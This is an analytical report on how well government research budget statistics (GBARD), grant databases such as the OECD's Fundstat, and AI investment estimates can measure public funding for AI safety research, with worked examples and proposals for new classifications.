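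The tables can't be used to set a lower limit above zero for AI safety spending, because they give no upper limit for the other research in the same chapter. If a reader knew that the other research in a chapter of 500 million cost at most 480 million, at least 20 million would have to be for AI safety.

Even the upper limit excludes public money that GBARD does not count, such as tax relief and, as OECD (2025) confirms, research funding from the EU budget.

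### What the fields of research add

Where countries divide chapters 12 and 13 by field of research, the upper limit falls further. Suppose a country's chapter 13 comes to 1,000 million:

| Field | Million |
|---|---|
| Natural sciences, including computer science | 350 |
| Engineering | 200 |
| Medical sciences | 180 |
| Social sciences | 150 |
| Humanities and the arts | 80 |
| Agricultural sciences | 40 |

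Someone interested only in technical work on AI could keep just the first two fields, which lowers the upper limit for the chapter from 1,000 million to 550 million. Including psychologists, lawyers and philosophers who work on AI safety raises it to 780 million. The lower limit is zero in both cases.

If the tables listed computer science separately, or with mathematics as the 1992 list did, the upper limit would fall further, but the lower limit would still be zero.

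The chapters other than 12 and 13 are not divided by field. In the EU they accounted for about €57.7 billion in 2025, so the upper limit on AI safety funding would be at least that high even if someone could prove chapters 12 and 13 contained no AI safety research. The US table by objective does not divide any chapter by field.

### Reading changes over time

Growth in AI safety spending is also hard to work out from the tables. If a government doubles its AI safety budget, the total for the relevant chapter should rise, other things being equal. But that total also includes changes in all the other research in the chapter, which are usually much larger.

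US chapter 6, industrial production and technology, is a good test because it includes NIST's budget, which covers CAISI, the US counterpart of an AI safety institute. Doubling CAISI's 2026 budget would add $11 million to the chapter. According to NCSES, the chapter rose from $952 million in 2021 to $5,761 million in 2022, an increase of 437 times that $11 million. It fell from $2,300 million in 2024 to $1,963 million in 2025, a drop of 31 times that $11 million.

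The likely cause is semiconductor research. The CHIPS and Science Act provided money for it in fixed yearly amounts, which BGR Group's *CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 Summary*, from a Washington lobbying firm, lists. Subtracting them from the chapter removes most of the swings:

| Fiscal year | Chapter 6, $ million | Chip research money, $ million | Remainder, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 952 | 0 | 952 |
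| 2022 | 5,761 | 5,000 | 761 |
| 2023 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2024 | 2,300 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| 2025 | 1,963 | 1,100 | 863 |

The close fit is good evidence that chip money caused the swings. NIST gives almost the same amount for 2025, $1,099 million.

The remainder still varies too much to reveal CAISI's budget. It fell by $137 million in 2025, more than twelve times the cost of doubling that budget. It didn't change in 2024, but NIST could have started an $11 million safety programme that year and cut $11 million from its fire research, or done neither, and the remainder would have been the same.

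Other spending will keep changing the chapter's total. Gates and Szakal report that the House of Representatives' version of NIST's 2027 budget includes $274.6 million for projects that members of Congress chose. That is about ten times what NIST requested for CAISI. Such projects received nothing in 2025.

The other large US chapters are no quieter. The table uses NCSES's figures for 2019 to 2025, without adjusting for inflation:

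| Chapter | Average yearly change, up or down, $ million | Smallest yearly change, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 6, industrial production and technology | 1,466 | 58 |
| 7, health | 2,686 | 580 |
| 13, general knowledge from other sources | 832 | 42 |
| 14, defence | 8,699 | 3,367 |

The smallest change in any of these chapters was almost four times the cost of doubling CAISI's budget. In chapter 13, where most university research on AI safety is counted, a new programme would have to cost over $800 million a year to match an average change.

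Small chapters can be volatile too. US chapter 11 (political and social systems) fell from $1,289 million in 2017 to $564 million in 2018. If the government had started a $100 million programme on AI and society that year, the chapter would still have shrunk by about half.

Europe has the same problem. Chapter 13's share of EU GBARD rose from 16.6% in 2024, according to EU Reporter's reprint of an earlier Eurostat release, to 18.4% in 2025. The increase of about €2.7 billion could have paid for 27 AI safety programmes of €100 million each, or for no new AI safety research at all.

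### Assuming a share

Another approach is to multiply a chapter's total by the likely share of AI safety research in it. For chapter 6, two shares seem reasonable. CAISI's budget was about 0.5% of the chapter in 2026, and NIST's whole AI programme was about 2.6%. Readers could use 0.5% if they count only CAISI, or 2.6% if they think most of NIST's work on measuring AI makes it safer.

| Fiscal year | Estimate with 0.5%, $ million | Estimate with 2.6%, $ million |
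|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 25 |
| 2022 | 29 | 150 |
| 2023 | 15 | 78 |
| 2024 | 12 | 60 |
| 2025 | 10 | 51 |

The second estimate is always 5.2 times the first because it uses a share of 2.6% instead of 0.5%, and the tables give no basis for choosing between them. Both columns also show AI safety research growing sixfold in 2022 and then halving, but only because Congress paid for chip research. The $51 million for 2025 equals NIST's AI budget that year because NIST's AI programme was also 2.6% of the chapter in 2025, so multiplying the chapter total by 2.6% gives the same figure.

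Applying the same shares to the whole US research budget gives about $1.0 billion or $5.2 billion for 2024. Both figures assume that AI safety makes up the same share of cancer research or missile development as it does of NIST's work, which nobody has shown.

A share that is right one year can also be badly wrong the next. CAISI's $11 million was 0.6% of NIST's regular funding in 2026. The 2027 request would give CAISI $27 million and reduce NIST's regular funding to $854 million, raising the share to 3.2%. A reader who kept using 0.6% would estimate CAISI's 2027 budget at $5 million and conclude that it had been cut by half.

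A reliable estimate of AI safety's share of a chapter total would have to come from examining the research itself, for instance by reading grant descriptions. But someone who had done that could add up the grants directly, and would need the chapter total only to extrapolate from a sample.

### Adding up known programmes

Adding up programmes governments have announced is more promising, because it starts from actual AI safety budgets. The table uses illustrative exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound and $0.70 to the Canadian dollar.

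| Programme | Yearly budget | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States, 2026 | $11 million | 11 |
| AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain, 2026/27, before its extra £120 million | £60 million | 78 |
| Canada's AI safety institute, average over five years | C$10 million | 7 |
| Total | | 96 |

This figure is roughly a lower bound for the three countries together. It leaves out military assurance, research council grants and all the university research that block grants pay for. It also leaves out ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has no published yearly budget.

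The total could still be higher than the amount budgeted for research. If routine tests took up a fifth of each institute's budget, only $77 million would belong in GBARD.

Sources disagree about the budget of even a single institute. NIST puts CAISI's 2026 budget at $11 million, within an AI programme of $56 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, gives $10 million and $55 million in a letter to members of Congress. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives CAISI an operating budget of $15 million. These differences hardly affect the $96 million, but they matter for measuring growth. If CAISI's budget rose to $27 million, the increase would be 170% from $10 million but 80% from $15 million.

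The sum can also grow because programmes are relabelled. If a research council renamed a 20 million robotics programme "safe robotics", the sum would rise by 20 million without any change in the research. The sum could also include the same money twice, for example if an institute and a research council each announced the full cost of a programme they funded together.

Budget documents can reduce the upper limit as well. NIST's request divides its 2026 laboratory funding by subject, so a reader can rule out neutron research ($53 million) and fire research ($51 million). The lines most likely to include AI safety are artificial intelligence ($56 million), cybersecurity and privacy ($88 million) and advanced manufacturing ($43 million), where some of the work might concern robots. Together they come to $187 million, which is a much better upper limit than the $2,140 million proposed for chapter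 6 that year. (It leaves out $405 million for outside projects that Congress chose, a few of which may involve AI.)

All of this information comes from national budget documents, and the GBARD tables add nothing to the $96 million or the $187 million. Subtracting known programmes from a chapter doesn't help either. For example, taking CAISI's $11 million out of chapter 6 leaves $2,129 million, which could contain a lot more AI safety research or none.

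### Revisions and delays

So far, the calculations have taken the published totals as exact. In fact, compilers revise them, often by more than a large AI safety programme costs. NCSES published preliminary figures for fiscal 2024 in December 2024 and final ones in March 2026:

| Chapter | Preliminary, $ million | Final, $ million | Revision, $ million | Revision, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Earth | 2,306 | 2,080 | −226 | −9.8 |
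| 2 Environment | 624 | 550 | −74 | −11.9 |
| 3 Space | 11,033 | 10,215 | −818 | −7.4 |
| 4 Transport, telecommunication, infrastructures | 1,970 | 2,525 | +555 | +28.2 |
| 5 Energy | 8,675 | 6,140 | −2,535 | −29.2 |
| 6 Industrial production and technology | 2,284 | 2,300 | +16 | +0.7 |
| 7 Health | 50,114 | 49,032 | −1,082 | −2.2 |
| 8 Agriculture | 3,457 | 3,221 | −236 | −6.8 |
| 9 Education | 767 | 819 | +52 | +6.8 |
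| 10 Culture and media | 32 | 5 | −27 | −84.4 |
| 11 Political and social systems | 580 | 669 | +89 | +15.3 |
| 13 General knowledge, other sources | 15,419 | 15,659 | +240 | +1.6 |
| 14 Defence | 106,658 | 106,127 | −531 | −0.5 |
| Total | 203,919 | 199,342 | −4,577 | −2.2 |

Chapter 6 had the smallest revision in dollars, $16 million, which was as large as the whole increase NIST wants for CAISI in 2027.

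A revision can reverse a trend. The preliminary figures showed energy research growing by 34% in 2024, while the final ones show it shrinking by 5%. One reason is that Congress had not yet passed the final budget when agencies supplied the preliminary figures, so they used the funding levels of a stopgap law. The 2025 figures also rest mainly on stopgap levels, so the fall in chapter 6 that year may turn out larger or smaller.

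The EU total has changed less. EU Reporter gives €127,916 million for 2024, and Eurostat now gives €127,144 million, which is €772 million (0.6%) lower. With the revised figure, growth in 2025 is 2.4% rather than 1.8%.

The OECD's revision was larger. In March 2025 it projected from ten countries' data that GBARD in the OECD area would rise by 0.5% in real terms in 2024, but a year later it reported a fall of 4.1%. Chapter 13 alone came to $73.2 billion across the OECD in 2023, at constant prices and adjusted for purchasing power. A 1% revision to that chapter would be $732 million, more than seven times the funding for the known programmes in the three countries above.

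Better data are also slow to appear. By March 2026 the OECD had a comparable 2025 figure for the United States, a fall of 7.9% in real terms, but its full analysis of that year won't appear until March 2027. CAISI's budget could more than double and be cut again before readers could compare the first year's chapter totals across countries.

### Priorities and technologies

A defender of the statistics could reply that they were never meant to provide an AI safety figure. Fabbri describes GBARD as reflecting government priorities for research, and NCSES calls it a recognised basis for "comparing countries' priorities". If a government funds AI to detect tumours, its priority is health, and the tables correctly show health. The tables also have no total for lasers or statistics, although researchers in every chapter use both.

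This is a good reply for AI in general, but a weaker one for AI safety in the narrow sense, because preventing harm from AI is a purpose, like preventing disease. If a government made preventing such harm a priority, the money would appear under general knowledge or industrial technology, and readers would get a slightly wrong idea of what the government wanted.

The sums are arguably too small to matter, since CAISI's budget is less than 0.01% of US federal research funding and a table of national priorities has to leave small items out. However, culture and media has its own row in the US table with only $5 million, less than half of CAISI's budget.

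Readers can use the tables to disprove some exaggerated claims about AI safety funding. For example, a claim that the US government budgeted $1 billion in 2024 for research on AI and society, all of it under chapter 11, would be false because the whole chapter came to $669 million.

The published tables also let readers compare the funding of known programmes with other research spending. The United States budgeted about 290 times as much for agricultural research in 2024 as it gave CAISI in 2026. This comparison is sound because both amounts are known, though readers may disagree about whether AI safety gets too little.

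Finally, the totals help readers interpret a programme's share of the research budget. If an AI safety programme had kept the same real funding in 2024 while total GBARD fell by 4.1%, its share would have grown by about 4.3%. A minister could truthfully say that AI safety was getting a larger part of the research budget, even though the programme's funding had not increased in real terms.

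## What do methods based on individual grants recover?

Many research funders publish a title, a short description and an amount for each grant. Someone who reads the descriptions can pick out AI safety projects that the chapter totals don't show separately. The OECD has done this for AI as a whole, and the Federation of American Scientists has tried it for safety at one American funder. The results depend heavily on the words and definitions researchers choose, and the method misses a lot of government research money because it isn't distributed through published grants.

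### The OECD's count of AI grants

In 2021 the OECD published *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*. It was a pilot study for Fundstat, an OECD project that analyses government research funding from the descriptions of individual grants. The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* explains the method. The researchers used 13 funding databases from eight countries and the EU:

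| Country | Funders or programmes |
|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Research Council |
| Britain | Research councils; Innovate UK |
| Canada | Canadian Institutes of Health Research; Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council |
| France | National Research Agency |
| Japan | Agency for Medical Research and Development; Grants-in-Aid for Scientific Research |
| Netherlands | Dutch Research Council |
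| Spain | National research plan |
| United States | National Institutes of Health (NIH); National Science Foundation (NSF) |
| European Union | Research programmes of the European Commission |

Some databases of this kind are confidential. In those cases, the OECD sends its program to the funder, which runs it and returns only the results.

To find the AI projects, the researchers first built a list of key terms:

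1. They combined two existing lists of AI terms, one from NIH's subject headings and one from an earlier research paper.
2. They used word2vec, a program that turns each term into a series of numbers, so that terms with similar uses get similar numbers.
3. They did the same for the words in a collection of AI journals, and picked out those whose numbers were close to those of the terms already on the list.
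4. They removed terms that were too ambiguous.
5. They repeated the search and the pruning with the text of the funding databases, since grant applicants may not write like journal authors.
6. They divided the final list into core terms, which clearly refer to AI, and non-core terms, which can also mean something else.

A project counted as AI-related if its description contained at least one core term or at least two non-core terms. "Machine learning" is a core term, but "neural network" is a non-core term because it can also refer to cells in a brain. A project that mentioned neural networks and no other term on the list would therefore not count.

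"AI-related" covers projects that develop AI and projects that use existing AI tools to achieve something new in another field. A biology project that uses machine learning to sort images of cells would count, as would a computer science project that develops a new way to train a model.

The pruning and the two-term rule reduce the number of projects the method counts by mistake, and the extra terms from journals and databases reduce the number it misses. But the OECD's summary gives no rate for either kind of error.

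By this method, AI-related funding rose about seventeenfold, from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. The rise is somewhat overstated because some databases did not cover the whole period. In the nine databases with a long common record, funding grew about 15% a year, from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. The OECD's summary doesn't mention an adjustment for inflation, but inflation could explain only a small part of this growth.

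NIH and NSF provided more than three quarters of the money the OECD counted over the period. ITIF, a Washington think tank, puts their combined AI funding at $1.6 billion in 2019, about 44% of that year's total. EU funding had doubled in a year, making the EU the largest single source. At NSF, AI's share of all funding rose from 1.1% in 2001 to 14.5% in 2019.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They end before chatbots came into wide use, and a list of terms from that time could not include newer ones such as "prompt injection".

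The researchers also identified 21 topics among the AI projects, using a statistical technique that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They arranged the topics under five themes: general AI techniques, fields such as computer vision, medical applications, other applications, and "prerequisites and impact", which includes education and social effects. None of the themes is safety, and the OECD's summary gives no share for robustness, explainability or ethics.

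Safety projects would probably be spread across the themes, much as they are across the fourteen chapters. A project on cameras that misread road signs would fit under the theme of fields, one on missed tumours under medical applications, and one on chatbots and voting under prerequisites and impact.

### Six grants and three ways to count them

An analyst could use the same method with a list of safety terms, but the choice of terms would matter even more than it does for AI. Suppose a research council has awarded six grants worth 15 million in total. A narrow list contains only "AI safety" and "alignment", the usual word for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A broad list adds "robust", "trustworthy" and "interpretable". The third method applies the OECD's rule to the broad list, with "AI safety" as the only core term. The last column shows what a careful reader of the full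 applications would count, using the broad sense of AI safety. All amounts are in millions.

| Description of the grant | Narrow list | Broad list | Broad list with the OECD's rule | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety tests for language models that deceive their users | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robust and trustworthy image recognition for cars in fog | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| An interpretable account of how language models do arithmetic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
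| Proof that a neural network's output stays within set limits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Robust forecasts of crop prices with machine learning | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster alignment of gene sequences with machine learning | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 13 | 5 | 8 |

The broad list gives a total 2.6 times that of the narrow list, and neither total is right. The narrow list misses most of the safety research and includes a genetics project, because biologists use "alignment" for something else. The broad list catches more safety research but also includes the crop forecasts, where "robust" means only that the forecasts hold up under different assumptions.

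The OECD's rule removes both mistakes but also drops the arithmetic project, whose description contains only one non-core term. The rule happens to give the same total as the narrow list, although the two share only one grant. All three methods miss the proof about neural networks because its description contains none of the terms.

Adding a phrase such as "set limits" to the list would catch the proof, but it would also bring in research on fishing quotas. The council could reduce the problem by having staff or applicants label safety grants directly.

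### Following a subject across funders

Fundstat has grown since 2021. FCT, Portugal's science foundation, says it combines 22 databases and that Portugal's register is being added. The OECD's *Government support and policies for sustainable innovation* uses a version with grants from 19 member countries and several EU programmes.

The pandemic was an early test of whether Fundstat could track funding for a new subject. In *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID-19* (2023), Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues used automatic classification to find relevant projects and map their main topics. They then divided the funding among the priorities in the World Health Organization's research plan for the disease and compared the results with a similar analysis of scientific publications.

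The abstract of the COVID-19 study mentions no link to the fourteen socio-economic objectives. One would have been informative because pandemic research had many purposes. For example, a vaccine trial would normally count as health, while a study of how school closures affected children's reading might count as education.

COVID-19 was also an easier subject than AI safety. Almost all research on the disease had to use its distinctive name, and no grant from before the pandemic could be about it. AI safety research goes by many names, and some of it began long before the term was common. The researchers also had an official set of categories from the World Health Organization's plan, but no set of categories for AI safety has similar standing.

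More recent work relies less on particular words. In *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025) trained a program on survey answers in which researchers judged how relevant their own work was to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health and clean energy. They then used the program to estimate the relevance of each project in Fundstat. It can link basic research to a goal that the project's description never mentions.

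The program can also divide a project's money among several goals. Suppose a grant of 10 million for an AI system that manages a hospital's electricity is 60% relevant to energy, 30% to health and 10% to industry. The program would assign 6 million to energy, 3 million to health and 1 million to industry, whereas GBARD would put all 10 million under the funder's primary objective. The OECD reports that for an average project, the main group of goals accounts for at most 70% of the money.

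Dividing the money this way probably makes a large difference for purposes that are often secondary. Energy and environmental goals accounted for about 20% of the funding in Fundstat in 2023, or nearly $40 billion. (The OECD's summary gives nearly $200 billion, which appears to be the total for all goals.) In the budget statistics, the median OECD country put less than 7% of its research budget under energy and environment that year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the UN's goals also include things like responsible consumption. But part of the gap is probably research that helps the environment while mainly serving another purpose.

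AI safety is not one of the UN's goals, but the approach could be adapted, for instance by asking AI researchers how far their projects help to prevent harm from AI and training a program on their answers. The program might then recognise the proof about neural networks in the example above as relevant to safety. But researchers might exaggerate the relevance of their work if they thought funders favoured safety.

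### How often would a program be wrong?

Norway's experience suggests that even people who read the applications would disagree about which ones are safety research. According to the OECD, the Research Council of Norway trained a program to judge whether more than 6,500 projects significantly helped or harmed six environmental aims. Two or three staff members first judged 559 of the projects by hand. For about 20% of those 559, two people strongly disagreed on at least one category. The council brought in a third person for these cases, but concluded that many had no obviously correct answer.

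The Norwegian council adjusted its program so that wrongly included projects and missed projects would roughly balance. This is sensible for estimating a total. If a program misses ten safety grants and wrongly includes ten others of the same size, the total is still correct, but the list of grants is wrong.

Missed grants and wrongly selected grants are less likely to balance out when the subject is rare. Suppose 100 of a funder's 10,000 grants are for AI safety, and a program finds 90 of them. If it also wrongly selects 1% of the other 9,900 grants, it adds 99 mistakes, for a total of 189 grants instead of 100. More than half of those would be about something else. A program that classifies about 99% of grants correctly could therefore be nearly useless for measuring AI safety research, unless someone checked its selection by hand.

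### Safety grants at one American funder

The most detailed grant-level estimate of safety funding is the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, which covers NSF's computing directorate from 2018 to 2022. A keyword search returned about 1,000 grants a year, including many that had little to do with AI. The federation drew a random sample of 100 grants from each year and sorted all 500 by hand, based on their titles and abstracts.

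The federation looked for "trustworthy AI", which it divided into four kinds of research:

- robustness and safety, such as making image recognition reliable in unfamiliar conditions
- interpretability, such as finding out which parts of a CV affect a hiring program's score
- fairness, such as removing racial bias from a model
- privacy, such as training a model without using private data

It put the remaining AI grants under general capabilities or applications. A grant could also have a second or third category.

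Trustworthy AI received roughly 10% to 15% of the directorate's AI funding each year. Robustness and safety received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy's share grew from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022. Including grants that focus only partly on trustworthy AI raises the overall share to about 18%.

The federation also puts all of NSF's AI research at nearly $800 million a year. The table applies the shares to that amount, although the shares come from the computing directorate alone. For comparison, it also includes a much lower figure from a table on the page of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Most of the other funders in that second table are philanthropists and AI companies, which suggests a narrow definition of safety.

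| What counts as AI safety at NSF | Share of AI funding | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| The LessWrong table's figure | 0.6% | 5 |
| Programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI | 2.5% | 20 |
| Grants mainly for robustness and safety | 6% | 48 |
| Grants mainly for any kind of trustworthy AI | 10–15% | 80–120 |
| The same, plus grants with a partial focus | 18% | 144 |

The highest figure is 29 times the lowest. Error or a difference in years may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the choice between a narrow and a broad definition.

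The estimates are also imprecise. If half of the 100 grants in a year's sample were about AI and all were the same size, a 6% share would be three grants, and one grant more or fewer would change the share by two percentage points. The federation does not report whether different people sorted the grants the same way, and it describes its results as "neither exact nor conclusive". The dollar amounts may be too high, since the Congressional Research Service's figures imply that NSF's AI funding was only about $636 million in 2024.

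Even so, the chapter totals lack this kind of information. All of NSF's research money goes into chapter 13, so $80 million to $120 million a year would be about 0.5% to 0.8% of the chapter at its 2024 level. This estimate is rough, but it is based on what the grants were for, as researchers describe it in their abstracts. GBARD, however, classifies spending by the funder's aim.

More recent grant-level counts of AI safety research are hard to find. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) classifies US federal funding notices about AI, but its categories describe what the money is supposed to produce. One covers the creation or use of AI tools for immediate public needs, and another covers research on AI. A notice also only invites applications, so counting notices doesn't show which projects received money.

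Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants related to AI from 2013 to 2024. This total covers all of AI, and a contract to supply an agency with AI software may involve no research.

### Estimating AI investment without reading grants

A different approach starts from national totals and estimates how much of each is for AI. The OECD and the European Commission published such a method in September 2025, in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines investment broadly, as putting resources into physical or intangible assets in the hope of future benefits. This includes research, computers, software and telecommunications equipment, as well as the pay of IT specialists and university teachers, staff training, brands, product design and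 the way a company organises itself.

For each of these items, the researchers take total spending from national accounts and other economic databases and multiply it by an "AI intensity coefficient", an estimate of AI's share. For research, the coefficient is the average of AI's share of a country's patents and its share of scientific publications. In Germany, AI accounted for 2.5% of patents and 15.1% of publications, so the method counts 8.8% of German research investment as AI, or €10.8 billion in 2023. Patents alone would give about €3 billion, and publications alone about €18.5 billion.

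The coefficient for software and equipment produces stranger results. It is the number of AI patents divided by the number of patents in information and communication technology. Romania had no AI patents in the data, so the method assigns it no investment in AI software or hardware. In Lithuania the ratio was 133%, because some AI patents fall outside the technology classes counted as information and communication technology. The method therefore assigns Lithuania a third more investment in AI software than its total investment in software.

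For the EU as a whole, the estimate for 2023 is €257 billion, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. An earlier estimate by the Commission's research centre put AI investment in 2020 at no more than €16 billion. Much of the difference comes from the new estimate's broader definition. The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* notes that the EU's target for AI investment was €20 billion a year by 2030. The new estimate is almost thirteen times that amount.

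Public investment in AI research makes up 2.11% of the €257 billion, or about €5.4 billion. But "public" here means that the work takes place in public administration, education, health or social work, regardless of who pays. Research that a ministry paid a robotics company to do to make its machines safer would count as private, while a university's test of a diagnostic AI would count as public even if a drug company paid for it. The results therefore don't show how much AI research is funded from government research budgets.

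Safety research has no coefficient either. The researchers could create one, perhaps from the share of publications on AI safety, but they would then be assuming that funding is proportional to publications. A single paper on the safety of language models can require expensive computing, while a philosopher can write several papers without any equipment.

Fonteneau and colleagues regard their method partly as a substitute for better official data. The 2025 System of National Accounts, the latest version of the international rules behind GDP, is the first to include AI as a type of asset, listed separately within computer software. Statisticians will normally value AI systems that organisations build for themselves at the cost of producing them. The first national estimates should arrive by 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, the OECD's *Measuring AI investment* lists updates for 2024 and 2025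 among the next steps.

The new accounts will probably contain little information about safety research. They will measure the value of AI systems as assets, and a university study of why models deceive their testers doesn't create an AI system that anyone can sell. Such a study would presumably still be counted as part of research in general. A company's work on making its own model safer might be included in the cost of the model, but without a separate figure.

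### Research that grant databases miss

Reading individual grants comes closer to measuring AI safety funding than multiplying national totals does, but it covers only money that funders record as grants. In the OECD's comparison with budget statistics, Fundstat covered an average of 58% of government research funding in 2021. Coverage varies between countries, and the OECD warns that the results for France and Germany may be especially unreliable.

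Defence is one of the largest gaps. None of the 13 databases in the 2021 study belongs to a defence ministry, although defence accounts for more than half of the American research budget. The study would miss a Pentagon project to stop drones from attacking ambulances, however good its list of terms was. Some descriptions of military research will also always be secret.

Block grants to universities, which make up 37% of government research budgets in the EU, are also missing because governments pay them without describing any projects.

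A third gap is research at AI safety institutes, because their own staff do much of it. The British and American institutes have a combined budget of around $89 million a year, most of which would not appear in research councils' databases. Grant databases are therefore most useful for finding small university projects missing from lists of announced programmes.

Adding the two kinds of figures together could count an institute's own grants twice. In Fundstat, some records describe whole programmes, while others describe part of a project or one agency's contribution to it. Counting records would therefore make some countries seem to have many more safety projects than others, even if they funded the same research.

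Dividing Fundstat totals by GBARD also doesn't give AI's share of government research funding, because Fundstat includes EU programmes and GBARD doesn't. Those programmes were the largest source of AI funding in 2019.

Finally, grant databases and budget statistics often assign the same money to different years. A grant database may show all of a three-year award in its first year, while GBARD counts the money in the years for which parliament budgets it. The two sources can differ widely. Government budgets for energy and environmental research in the OECD area grew by 29% in 2023, boosted by a large Japanese programme, but in Fundstat the share of funding for these goals fell back to its pre-pandemic level.

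## Would a new category or a finer classification solve the problem?

Four changes might make AI safety research easier to see: an AI line in the list of objectives, secondary objectives for budget items, a separate statistical series on the subject, and finer codes in national grant systems. They would produce very different figures. Suppose a government pays for the work below, with amounts in millions and AI safety in the broad sense:

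| Work | Cost | Safety research | AI line | Separate series | Safety code for research council grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research council grant on training language models faster | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Research council grant on models that deceive their testers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI safety institute (20 for research, 10 for routine tests) | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Health ministry study of tumours that a diagnostic AI misses | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
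| Defence ministry check that drones abort when ordered | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety research by university staff on a block grant | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 105 | 55 | 70 | 50 | 10 |

Secondary objectives have no column because they would give no figure for AI at all.

### An AI line in the list

Governments now budget money specifically for AI, and Eurostat wants the list to reflect changes in research budgets. If the list had an AI category, national compilers could move a grant for research on deceptive models from chapter 13 to a heading that at least named the subject.

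The usual objection to adding a category for AI is that the classification lists purposes, and AI is a means of achieving them. For example, AI is one way for a hospital to find tumours.

Chapter 3, on space, counts against this objection because it shows that a subject can have a chapter without having a single purpose. The OECD concedes that civil space research is "not in general concerned with particular objectives". Some of it advances general knowledge, as astronomy does, and some serves a practical use, such as telecommunications satellites. The OECD keeps the chapter anyway because it makes reporting easier for countries with large space programmes.

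The reason for keeping a separate category for space is an argument against adding one for AI. Space money is easy to find because one agency often holds most of it, as NASA does in the United States. American AI research is spread over many agencies, so compilers would have to search each agency's budget for it.

Eurostat would also have to decide whether an AI line should cover research that uses AI for another purpose, such as the tumour study. The table assumes that the line covers only research about AI itself, so the tumour study stays under health. If the line worked like the space chapter, which includes civil satellites whatever their use, it would include the tumour study too. The AI line would then show 78 million, and the health figure would fall by 8 million. As more medical research uses AI, the health chapter would leave out a growing share of health research.

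Neither version separates safety from the rest of AI. In the example, 40 of the 70 million pays for faster training, and if a government cut its safety grants to fund more of that work, the reported figure would not change.

A line for AI safety alone would fit the list better in principle, since preventing harm is a purpose. In the example, it would include 30 million of the 55 million, made up of the grant on deceptive models and the institute's research. The drone and tumour projects would stay under defence and health, because each item can have only one primary objective. The line would also be tiny, whereas Eurostat wanted chapters of more equal size.

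The OECD has had the same difficulty with software. Its *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025) points out that statistics by industry can miss the software that car makers and drug companies develop for themselves. Statistics by field of research also miss some, because a project in bioinformatics has to go under either computing or medicine. An American survey avoided the problem by asking companies what percentage of their research was for software, whatever else it was for. For 2021, the figure was nearly 43%. The OECD concludes that measuring software research requires a question of this kind, in which categories can overlap. Measuring AI safety research probably requires one too, which is an argument against adding any new chapter.

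Compilers would also need a definition of AI. The same OECD document quotes three official ones. The OECD's own covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Eurostat's definition for business surveys lists technologies such as speech recognition and deep learning. A draft for the new national accounts refers to capabilities that emulate human recognition, reasoning, communication and prediction. A program that learns to predict pump failures from vibrations clearly meets the OECD's definition, but it is debatable whether it emulates a human capability, as the third definition requires.

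A new field of research would be easier to add than a new chapter. The UN Statistics Division's *Fields of Research and Development classification (FORD)* says that the six broad fields are meant to stay fixed, while the 42 sub-fields can change as new areas of knowledge emerge. Biotechnology and nanotechnology entered the list this way in 2006. According to the OECD, its experts had set up a task force in 2002 partly because of these two technologies and information technology.

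An AI sub-field would be more useful in surveys of research performers than in GBARD, where the OECD recommends only the six broad fields. Nanotechnology, for example, has its own sub-field, but in GBARD it is counted under engineering and not reported separately.

### Secondary objectives

The OECD already allows compilers to give every budget item a secondary objective, if they have the information. It considers secondary objectives useful for comparing particular objectives between countries and over time, and for checking how much the results depend on the choice of primary objective.

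Recording a second objective would do almost nothing to identify AI safety research, because that objective would come from the same list of fourteen. A compiler might record the tumour study under health first and industrial production second, if the ministry also hoped to help manufacturers. The grant on deceptive models might go under general knowledge first and public administration second. A reader would learn more about what the funders wanted but would find no mention of AI in either entry.

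Recording secondary objectives also risks counting money twice, which the OECD mentions as a drawback for comparisons. If a reader added the primary and secondary figures, the 8 million for the tumour study would become 16 million. A country that recorded secondary objectives carefully would then seem to spend more on almost everything than one that did not. The OECD's suggested reporting table has no row for secondary objectives, so these records would stay in national databases unless countries agreed to exchange them.

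It would be better to mark each item yes or no for AI safety, separately from the fourteen chapters. The tumour study would still count as health, and a reader could add up the marked items without changing the chapters. Norway's research council did something similar when it judged projects against six environmental aims. Eurostat's quality report form also has space for countries to add their own special categories.

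Budget lines rarely contain enough detail to support additional breakdowns of GBARD. When countries tried some, such as by type of grant, only a limited number could supply most of the figures from budget data. The rest would have had to ask ministries and agencies. The OECD therefore decided against recommending these breakdowns as part of GBARD, and suggested that countries wanting them survey government bodies separately. A marker for AI safety would face the same problem, particularly in countries that assign codes to whole institutions.

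### A separate series on the subject

Energy research has had such a series for half a century. *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), covers 34 countries and the EU, with figures going back to 1974 for some of them. It is separate from GBARD and uses its own definitions. National experts fill in a questionnaire that divides energy research into nine groups, which are subdivided into 292 technologies.

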